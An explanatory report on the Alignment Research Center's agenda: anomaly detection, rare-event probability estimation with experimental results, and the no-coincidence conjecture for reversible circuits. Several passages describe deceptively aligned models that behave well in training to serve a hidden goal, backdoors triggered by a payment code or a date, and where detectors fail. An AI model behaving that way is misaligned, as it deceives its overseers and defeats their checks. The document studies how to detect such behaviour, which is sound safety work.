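In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras pointed at it, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's name for the problem of extracting facts that a model represents internally but doesn't report.) The owner wants to use the model to choose between plans for guarding the diamond. Under a good plan, the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond because it will still be there. Under a bad plan, the diamond will be gone, but the model will correctly predict the same images because someone will have tampered with the feed or left a fake. The owner therefore can't tell the plans apart by looking at the predicted images.

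The owner first collects trusted examples, in which the diamond appeared to stay in the vault and nobody tampered with anything. The owner then tries to explain why the model keeps predicting an undisturbed diamond on these examples. This pattern is very specific, because the image is a complicated arrangement of millions of pixels that looks consistent from different angles and hardly changes from frame to frame. We would therefore expect the pattern to have a reason, by the no-coincidence principle.

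That explanation has to be about the model's weights and inputs. The model predicts the pattern because its developers trained it to match reality, but that is equally true when it predicts a tampered feed. If the model works by simulating physics, a more useful explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms and reaches the cameras, so each frame looks like the last.

The owner then considers a new plan for which the model also predicts an undisturbed diamond, and flags the plan unless the same explanation accounts for this prediction. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames. The frames still match, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit the explanation. Atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas a swap is a very large disturbance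 that happens to leave the picture unchanged.

ARC's version of anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model might process a strange-looking scene normally, or an ordinary-looking one through a mechanism it almost never uses.

### Which reasons count as normal

A real explanation would have many parts, and the trusted examples might include a little tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano therefore proposes a rule that assumes the worst. In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons, with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ on the trusted data. The owner doesn't know which of them are bad, but is confident that the bad ones make up no more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if it covers everything except that fraction:

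$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

For a new input, the algorithm looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the model's prediction. If some plausibly good set fails to explain the prediction, the owner treats it as suspicious.

For example, suppose that in 95% of the trusted cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 4.99% the lock stops a thief, and in 0.01% someone secretly tampers with the cameras. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1%, so a plausibly good set must cover at least 99.9% of cases. If the lock stops a thief in a new case, the case passes, because no set without the lock covers more than 95.01%. If someone tampers with the cameras, the algorithm flags the case, because the other two reasons cover 99.99%.

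The rule would also flag an innocent reason that accounts for less than 0.1% of the trusted cases, or a defence that never occurred in them. To avoid flagging new defences, Christiano suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. An effective defence affects both the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately.

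Explanations of real networks won't split neatly into separate reasons, so the general version of the algorithm selects parts of one large explanation. This works only if the parts behave like terms in a sum. If one could divide the explanation in any way, one could always leave out exactly what applies to the new input, and the method would flag every new input.

Christiano hoped that the same method would detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves a hidden goal. His example is a model that predicts videos but whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips made. In training, it predicts accurately because this keeps it in use. Once deployed, it might get more paperclips made by predicting falsely. The same parts of the network could produce both kinds of prediction. But an explanation of the training behaviour would cover only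 how predictions vary with the model's beliefs about the world, and after deployment they would vary with which falsehoods were useful.

ARC had no working method for this in 2022. About a third of its research went to defining explanations, a third to using them to detect anomalies, and a third to finding them. Christiano thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find explanations for real models. He also thought that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, might provide a different definition of an explanation.

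### Tests with statistical stand-ins

Researchers can test anomaly detectors without a definition of explanation by building models with a known unusual mechanism. Christiano recommended starting with backdoors. In the bank's case, an insider might train the fraud network to approve any transfer with a certain code in its payment reference. Given the network and one such transfer, a detector should detect that the approval came from the backdoor. This is much easier than deciding whether a network contains a backdoor without seeing a transfer that uses the code. To make the test demanding, Christiano suggested that the defender should have to commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

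Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published a related benchmark in 2023. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), they generated stories, questions about them, and "measurements" of the answers, with some of the measurements wrong. They set aside a trusted set of measurements known to be correct and looked for classifiers that could pick out the false ones in the rest of the data.

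Johnston and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, and Chakraborty then tested anomaly detection itself on two open-weight language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a quirk by training it to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science and several other subjects. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions that used the other twelve names of each kind. An earlier version with only one Alice and one Bob was usually easier, probably because a detector could do well just by recognising the name.

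The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the averages over all the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
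| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama never properly learned the quirk for hemispheres, science or sentence implication, so the detectors had little to find, which explains some of their low scores. It did learn the quirk for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance on average. Mistral showed hardly any quirk on modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.88, which suggests that they were responding to something other than how the model reached its answer, perhaps the names.

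The best single detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it needed unlabelled test cases to learn from. Among detectors that had only the trusted data, which is all that would be available if the first failure were a disaster, the best averages were 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might help in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

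None of these detectors used a formal heuristic explanation. Most relied on statistics about activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A typical one, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a new case's activations are from the trusted average, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. Another used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, and counted features that had never been active on trusted data. The scores of these two detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the more elaborate one made almost the same distinctions as the simpler one.

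Attribution patching was the closest thing to an explanation in the experiment, and it estimates how much altering a particular part of the network would change the answer. This method did worse overall than the activation statistics, though it sometimes beat chance where they didn't. So the experiment measured how well simple outlier detection works on quirky models, but it didn't test ARC's own proposal, which depends on an explanation of the normal behaviour.

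### Events too rare to sample

Low probability estimation has a more definite goal than anomaly detection, because it doesn't depend on what counts as a normal reason. The task is to estimate the probability that a model produces a certain kind of output on inputs drawn from a certain distribution, both precisely defined.

Random sampling cannot do this for very rare events. An event with a probability of $10^{-18}$ happens about once in $10^{18}$ samples, which would take roughly 32,000 years to draw at a million samples per second.

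ARC has a simple example of how a model's structure could help. Suppose a program that checks a model's outputs for catastrophes raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of an alarm is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Estimating this takes about 3 million samples, a million for each condition. The estimate is rough, because a one-in-a-million event occurs on average once in a million samples. Measuring each condition to within about 10% would still take only 100 million samples per condition.

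The smaller number of samples is enough only if the conditions are independent. Suppose that whenever one of them holds, each of the other two has a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding. The probability of an alarm would then be as high as $10^{-12}$, a million times the estimate, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. Independence has to be established from the structure of the model, and ARC wants explanations for this purpose.

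Such small probabilities matter partly because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well unless the documents it reads suggest the year is 2032. Developers commonly address bad behaviour with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause it and train the model on them. Here they might change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model could notice other details that don't fit.

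With a good estimator, the developers could randomise whatever they can't guess, such as the president's name, instead of having to produce a convincing article. A tiny fraction of the randomised articles would be convincing by luck. The estimator might then identify three neurons in the model that each detect one detail, and show that the bad behaviour occurs when all three are active. Training the model to lower the estimated probability of this behaviour could remove it before anyone had seen an example.

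The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that these estimates could be useful even if they are imprecise. A harmless model would take a complicated catastrophic action only by accident, while a deceptive one would do so whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity. That should happen far more often, though perhaps still too rarely for testers to see. ARC similarly argues that a skilled tamperer with the vault might leave detectable traces only once in a trillion attempts, but an estimator could pick up that probability, and the owner could then train the guarding system to reduce it.

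### Wu and Hilton's experiments

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimators on small language models with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. The rare event was that a particular token, such as "tree", got the highest score. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including random English words, Spanish text fragments and strings of hexadecimal characters, with each token chosen independently of the others.

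To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They selected up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would usually not produce a given token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when three specific tokens appear in three specific places, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true probability is $10^{-9}$. If we raise each token's probability to one half, the event happens in an eighth of the samples. Each occurrence then counts for only

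$$\left(\frac{1/1000}{1/2}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-9},$$

and an eighth of this is $10^{-9}$, the right answer. The difficulty is to find out which tokens to make more common. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adjusts the probabilities at each position separately, according to how much each token seems to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that only work together.

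Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the presumption of independence. It records the model's final activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. QLD then calculates what fraction of these would produce the target token, using sorting to avoid checking them one by one. If the two parts are independent and matter equally, QLD needs only about $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples for an event with probability $p$, or some 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event.

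Wu and Hilton compared these methods with two simple baselines, one that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and one that always gives the same estimate. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, they measured the error by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high a loss of 1.4, so the measure penalises missed dangers more than false alarms.

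| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate every time | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models, and its random-walk version was clearly better on the largest. Even so, importance sampling was not very accurate. For a single token, a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. QLD did much better than the baselines on the smallest model, but its advantage was much smaller on the larger ones. Many more samples helped QLD only up to a point, so Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was limiting it.

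ARC remained more interested in methods like QLD, because importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that cause the event. It would fail on SHA-256, because nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, whereas assuming independence works there. Using importance sampling to make a model safer would also mean finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. But QLD was only a first step towards what ARC wanted, because it uses only the last layer's activations and doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce them.

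The setting was also very different from the failures people worry about. A developer who feared one particular token could simply block it, but a harmful plan might take thousands of tokens to write.

### Later estimates of rare behaviour

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and distributions and found that the ranking of the methods depends on how they are scored. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. QLD never had this problem, but it tended to overestimate, since two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on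 each other.

Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method keeps the sets of activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also treats the individual coordinates of the activations as independent after rescaling.

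Other researchers have since studied full responses from larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question when it picks its words partly at random. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each. They also altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, and corrected for the change by importance sampling. This gave about the same estimates as plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

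In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long answers using a step-by-step method that needs no access to a model's internals. They applied it to ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results allow comparisons between models but don't show how often real users would see the behaviour.

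Methods that rely on finding examples of a rare event work best when a model can come close to the event without reaching it. For example, a sampler can start from an answer that is somewhat too long and use it to find a longer one. A backdoor that opens only for a random password may give no sign that a guess is nearly right, in which case these methods would do no better than guessing passwords.

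ARC itself turned to theoretical work. By October 2025, according to Hilton, its researchers were studying simpler networks with random weights. They hoped to show that, for these networks, a method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

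## 2023 to February 2025: The conjecture and how it was reached

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has plans for detecting anomalies and estimating rare failures that only work if suitable explanations exist. Its researchers believed that such explanations do exist, and in 2023 they turned this belief into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Eric Neyman published the conjecture in February 2025 in ARC's post on Gowers's principle. By then ARC had not worked on it directly for some time, but Neyman wrote that ARC's belief in its overall research agenda still rested partly on the conjecture.

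### What the conjecture states

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that turn $3n$ input bits into $3n$ output bits. A circuit $C$ has property P if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. For example, when $n=2$, the circuit takes six bits, and 16 of its 64 inputs end in 00. P holds if none of those 16 inputs gives an output ending in 00.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$ and then accepts or rejects, such that:

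- for every circuit $C$ with property P, $V$ accepts $C$ with some $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of $C$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no $\pi$ with which $V$ accepts.

$V$ is a single program that must work for circuits of every size. The advice may depend on the circuit, and finding it may take any amount of time, because the conjecture only requires the advice to exist. The limit on its length rules out a table of all $2^{2n}$ relevant outputs. ARC suspects that advice roughly proportional in length to the size of the circuit is enough.

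Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a program that always accepts meets the first and one that always rejects meets the second. Meeting both is hard because $V$ must accept every circuit with property P, including rare and contrived ones, while wrongly accepting at most a small fraction of random circuits.

$V$ is allowed to accept some circuits that lack P, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. It only has to show that the circuit differs from a typical random one in a way that could make P true. For instance, $V$ could accept every circuit whose mix of gates is very unlike a random circuit's, and need advice only for the rest. ARC concedes that the conjecture is weaker than the informal idea behind it, since some $V$ might work with advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

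ARC suggests defining a random circuit as one with $n^2$ random layers. Each layer randomly divides the $3n$ wires into $n$ groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates. For $n=20$, this gives 8,000 gates on 60 wires. ARC thinks the exact definition probably matters little if the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits well.

But the choice of gates matters. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that circuits of two-bit gates can compute only affine functions, in which each output bit is the XOR of some input bits, possibly flipped. $V$ could check whether such a circuit has property P by solving linear equations, without advice. The conjecture would also be trivial for circuits made only of Toffoli gates. These gates leave an input of all zeros unchanged, so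 the circuits never have property P, and $V$ could reject them all.

### How unlikely property P is

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that $C$ shuffles the $2^{3n}$ possible strings completely at random. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. On average, then, $2^n$ inputs violate P. If we treat the outputs as independent, the chance that no input violates P is

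$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

The outputs are not quite independent, because two inputs can't share one. For $n=1$ we can find the exact probability by hand. Four of the eight strings end in 0, and P requires the circuit to send these four to the four strings that end in 1. There are 70 ways to choose four strings out of eight, all equally likely, so the probability is 1 in 70. The general formula is

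$$\binom{2^{3n}-2^{2n}}{2^{2n}} \bigg/ \binom{2^{3n}}{2^{2n}}.$$

| $n$ | Wires | Estimate $e^{-2^n}$ | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13.5% | 1.43% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.034% | 0.010% |
| 10 | 30 | $2 \times 10^{-445}$ | $7 \times 10^{-446}$ |

The estimate is too high by a factor that approaches $e$ (about 2.7) as $n$ grows. That makes no practical difference to numbers this small.

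The conjecture as written fails for $n=1$, but this is harmless because the conjecture is about large $n$. When $n=1$, ARC's random circuit is a single random gate, and 1.43% of such circuits have property P. $V$ must accept all of these, so it can't reject 99% of circuits.

For large $n$, the estimated probability of P is so small that multiplying it by the number of possible circuits still gives far less than 1. For $n=20$, ARC's recipe can produce fewer than $2^{190{,}000}$ different circuits, while the estimated probability of P is about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. If circuits behaved like random permutations in this respect, we would expect no circuit of this size to have property P.

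### Why some circuits have it anyway

Neyman gives a simple example of such a circuit. It has $3n$ NOT gates, one on each wire, which flip every bit. An input that ends in $n$ zeros therefore gives an output that ends in $n$ ones, so P holds for an obvious reason.

The estimate is so far off here because circuits of practical size compute only a tiny and unusual selection of permutations. He and O'Donnell (2024) note in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* that almost all the permutations that reversible circuits can compute on $m$ bits require roughly $2^m$ gates. For 60 wires, that is about $10^{18}$ gates, compared with 8,000 in ARC's circuits.

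In a small circuit, a few gates can be enough to guarantee P. The last wire in one of ARC's random circuits passes through one gate in each layer, and 1 in 35 of the possible gates either always keeps the bit on that wire or always flips it. The chance that all $n^2$ gates on the wire are of this kind is $35^{-n^2}$. Half the time, the number of flips is then odd, so a 0 on the last wire always comes out as a 1, and P holds whatever the rest of the circuit does. For $n=20$, the probability of this is about $10^{-618}$, while a random permutation has P with a probability of about $10^{-455{,}000}$. P is therefore far more likely to come from this mechanism than from chance.

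ARC conjectures that something similar is true of every circuit with property P, though the structure might be much harder to find than a flipped wire.

### Treating a random circuit as a random permutation

The estimate $e^{-2^n}$ is for random permutations. ARC applies it to random circuits by relying on another conjecture, that large random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. A family of circuits is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time program can distinguish its members from random permutations by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, trace this idea to a 1996 paper by Gowers, where it is only implicit.

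Nobody has proved it. According to Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, it was still wide open in October 2026, and a proof would settle one of the most famous problems in computer science by showing that P differs from NP. (Here P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time and has nothing to do with property P.)

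ARC relied on a version in which the circuit needs only about $n$ layers, up to logarithmic factors. O'Donnell and He had derived this version from a 2004 conjecture by Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff about four-wise independence. A random circuit is four-wise independent if its outputs on any four different inputs are distributed like four different strings drawn at random. Roughly, the 2004 conjecture was that a sequence of simple random steps must be pseudorandom if it has this property or very nearly has it.

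Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) disproved that conjecture in December 2025. In *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*, they constructed simple steps whose combination is four-wise independent but easy to tell from a random permutation. Their result removes one of the arguments that ordinary random circuits are pseudorandom, but it doesn't show that they aren't, because the steps were specially designed.

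However, we can show that P is rare without assuming pseudorandomness. He and O'Donnell proved that random circuits whose gates act on neighbouring wires become almost independent for any fixed number of inputs at a depth roughly proportional to $n$. We only need independence for pairs of inputs, which implies that the number of inputs violating P has a mean of about $2^n$ and a variance of at most about $2^n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this number is zero is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, or about $2^{-n}$. For $n=20$, that is about one in a million. This bound is far weaker than $e^{-2^n}$, but it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

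The conjecture has a small ambiguity about which random circuits $V$ must reject. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up post, uses a slightly weaker version in which $V$ must reject 99% of the random circuits that lack property P, rather than 99% of all random circuits. The two versions are almost the same if only a tiny fraction of circuits have P.

### A version about triangles that was too easy

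Before settling on circuits, ARC's researchers tried to formalise the principle for graphs. The graphs have three groups of $n$ points, with lines, called edges, only between points in different groups. Each of the $3n^2$ possible edges is present with probability $p$, about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A triangle is one point from each group with all three edges between them present.

There are $n^3$ possible triangles, each present with probability $p^3$, so the expected number is about $n^{1.5}$. The variance is also of order $n^{1.5}$, so the standard deviation is of order $n^{0.75}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, a typical graph has about 3 million edges and a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000 triangles.

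ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least about $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, which is somewhat more than 10 million in the example. Such a graph is about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ standard deviations above the mean. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, the probability of this would be around $e^{-n^{2+2\varepsilon}/2}$, so small that we wouldn't expect even one such graph among all $2^{3n^2}$ possible graphs. ARC later applied the same standard to circuits.

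The no-coincidence statement for triangles is that there is a verifier that reads a graph and an advice string and can tell graphs with this many triangles from almost all random graphs. It must accept every large enough graph with this many triangles when given suitable advice, and reject almost every random graph whatever the advice. The verifier must run in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of edges, and the length of the advice must also be proportional to the number of edges. Without the time limit the statement would be trivial, because a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles.

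One can prove this statement with standard linear algebra. The verifier first counts the edges in total and at each point, and accepts if these counts are unusual. Otherwise, the extra triangles must come from edges that are unevenly placed in some other way. The advice then gives a weight to every point in two of the groups, with the squares of the weights in each group adding up to 1. The verifier multiplies the weights at the two ends of each edge between these groups, adds up the products, and subtracts the total that evenly spread edges would give.

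For a random graph, the result is at most about $n^{0.25}$ for any choice of weights. If the result for some other graph is at most $s$ for every choice of weights, then a standard matrix inequality limits the number of extra triangles to $s$ times $n^{1.5}$, because each pair of groups has about $n^{1.5}$ edges. So if a graph has $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles, some choice of weights must give a result of about $n^{0.25+\varepsilon}$ or more, which the verifier can recognise as too large for a random graph.

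Every case can therefore be explained in one way, by an uneven arrangement of edges that a list of weights can reveal. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with any fixed number of sides, using graphs whose points are divided into groups arranged in a ring. They also extended it to permanents. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to be interesting, even though computing a permanent exactly is #P-hard.

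### Two failed versions for ordinary circuits

Boolean circuits can express a much wider range of mathematics. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One can encode it with a circuit that reads five numbers $k, p, q, a, b$ and outputs 1 if $p+q=2k$ and $ab$ equals neither $p$ nor $q$. The conjecture is then that for every $k > 1$ there are $p, q > 1$ such that the circuit outputs 1 for all $a, b > 1$.

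ARC first considered ordinary circuits with $n$ input bits and one output bit. The surprising property was outputting 1 on every input, which a random function does with probability $2^{-2^n}$. As before, a verifier would have to accept every circuit with this property given suitable advice and reject 99% of random circuits.

But random circuits can be very unlike random functions. Suppose the first layer of a wide circuit contains every input bit and its negation, so exactly half of its wires carry a 1 whatever the input. Each later layer consists of AND gates that read two random wires from the layer before. About a quarter of the gates in the first AND layer output 1, about a sixteenth in the second, and only about one in 4 billion in the fifth. Almost every gate in a deep layer outputs 0 on every input, so a constant output isn't surprising.

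*Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) analysed this effect for very wide random circuits. Circuits with only AND gates, or only OR gates, all end up computing a single function as they get deeper. The paper also shows that very deep random neural networks with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, compute only constant functions when the final output is reduced to a single bit. But deep circuits of majority gates, which output whichever value most of their inputs have, are equally likely to compute any Boolean function, given suitable inputs. So Neyman's statement that deep random circuits are mostly constant is true for some natural choices of gates but not all.

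Even with better gates, this version would have been too easy to satisfy. A verifier can run the circuit on 20 fixed inputs and accept if it outputs 1 each time. This verifier needs no advice and accepts every circuit that always outputs 1. If random circuits behave like random functions, it accepts only about one in a million random circuits. Passing these tests is purely inductive evidence, like the bank's million tests.

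The next version used circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and the surprising property was that the output is never all zeros. A random function has this property with probability about $e^{-2^n}$, as before. Sampling no longer helps, because a random function gives all zeros on only one input in $2^n$. With $n=100$, a verifier would have to try about $10^{30}$ inputs to find one that gives all zeros. If it tried only a few and accepted when none did, it would accept nearly every random circuit.

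This version still had the problem of constant outputs. If each output bit is fixed at a random value regardless of the input, the output is never all zeros unless every bit is fixed at 0. Deep random circuits whose gates cause this would therefore nearly always have the property that was supposed to be surprising.

Reversible circuits can't collapse to a constant because they never send two different inputs to the same output. Canetti and colleagues find it plausible that random reversible circuits become steadily more random as they grow, which natural kinds of random Boolean circuit don't seem to do.

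The property also had to change, because a reversible circuit produces every possible output, including all zeros. ARC therefore considers only inputs that end in $n$ zeros, which leaves $2n$ bits free, and looks only at the last $n$ output bits, so the input and output sizes match the previous version. As far as ARC knows, this solves both problems, though Neyman acknowledges that a clever sampling method might still make the conjecture trivial. ARC would then revise the statement, because its main interest is the informal claim.

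### Why property P is hard to decide

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any question in coNP. To show this, Neyman starts with an ordinary circuit $D$ that has $n$ input bits and one output bit. $D$ is satisfiable if it outputs 1 on at least one input, and deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is a standard coNP-hard problem. He then defines a reversible circuit $C$ on three blocks of $n$ bits each, $x$, $y$ and $z$:

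$$C(x,y,z) = \begin{cases} (x,y,z) & \text{if } D(x)=1,\\ (x,y,\bar z) & \text{if } D(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

where $\bar z$ is $z$ with every bit flipped. $C$ never changes $x$, so applying it twice restores the original input.

Now let $z$ be all zeros. If $D(x)=1$ for some $x$, then $C$ leaves $(x,y,z)$ unchanged, so the output ends in $n$ zeros and P fails. If $D(x)=0$ for every $x$, then $C$ always turns the final zeros into ones, and P holds. So $C$ has property P exactly when $D$ is unsatisfiable.

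In a footnote, Neyman reverses this, saying that P holds if and only if the original circuit is satisfiable. The case $n=1$ with $D(x)=x$ is a counterexample because $D$ is satisfiable but $C$ leaves the input 100 unchanged, so P fails. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, which needs the corrected version because unsatisfiability is coNP-hard.

The block $y$ brings the total to $3n$ bits. Its wires can also serve as scratch space for computing $D$ with three-bit gates, even though their starting values are unknown. For example, suppose we want to flip a bit $t$ exactly when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, and we have one spare wire $s$. We flip $t$ if $s$ and $c$ are both 1, flip $s$ if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and then repeat these two steps. This restores $s$ to its original value, and the two changes to $t$ add up to

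$$sc + (s+ab)c = abc$$

in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. By nesting such steps, one can compute any logical formula with polynomially many gates, and formulas are enough to establish coNP-hardness.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* adds that P is in coNP, since a single input that violates P proves that P is false. The problem is therefore coNP-complete, or among the hardest in coNP. If $V$ were never allowed to accept a circuit without property P, its advice strings would be certificates for a coNP-complete problem, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equalled coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short certificate, and the conjecture would follow. ARC therefore calls the conjecture a much weaker version of NP = coNP. ARC thinks that NP and coNP are different, so the conjecture depends on $V$ being allowed to make mistakes on up to 1% of random circuits.

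### A circuit with property P by luck

An example from ARC shows why $V$ needs this freedom. Suppose that a reversible circuit neither reads nor changes its first $n$ bits, and that it has no discernible structure on the other $2n$. Whether it has property P now depends only on the $2n$ active bits. There are $2^n$ ways to set these so that the last $n$ are zeros, and each gives an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. The chance that none does is

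$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^n} \approx \frac1e \approx 37\%.$$

So about 37% of these circuits have property P, and only luck separates them from the other 63%. Once we know that the first $n$ wires are idle, P is no longer an outrageous coincidence, so the no-coincidence principle doesn't imply that there is any further reason for it. But $V$ has to accept every circuit with property P. If it can't distinguish the 37% from the rest, it must accept them all because of the idle wires. A proof checker could never do this, because most of these circuits don't have property P.

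Accepting circuits with idle wires barely increases the fraction of random circuits that $V$ accepts, because idle wires are extremely rare in random circuits. Of the possible three-bit gates on a given wire, only 1 in 1,680 neither changes the wire's value nor uses it. In ARC's recipe a wire passes through $n^2$ gates, so for $n=20$ the chance that a particular wire stays idle throughout is about $10^{-1290}$.

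The same reasoning applies to circuits in which P is still unlikely. If only $n-5$ wires are idle, we would expect 32 inputs to violate P, and the chance that none does is about $e^{-32}$, or 1 in 80 trillion. When $n$ is large, there are far more than 80 trillion such circuits, so some should have property P by luck. $V$ has to accept those too, even though their idle wires leave P very improbable.

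## 2025 and 2026: Reasons to think the conjecture true or false

ARC believes the conjecture mainly because property P is far too unlikely to arise by accident in any circuit of practical size. Circuits that have P must therefore have some structure that produces it, and ARC expects that a verifier can always identify this structure when given short advice.

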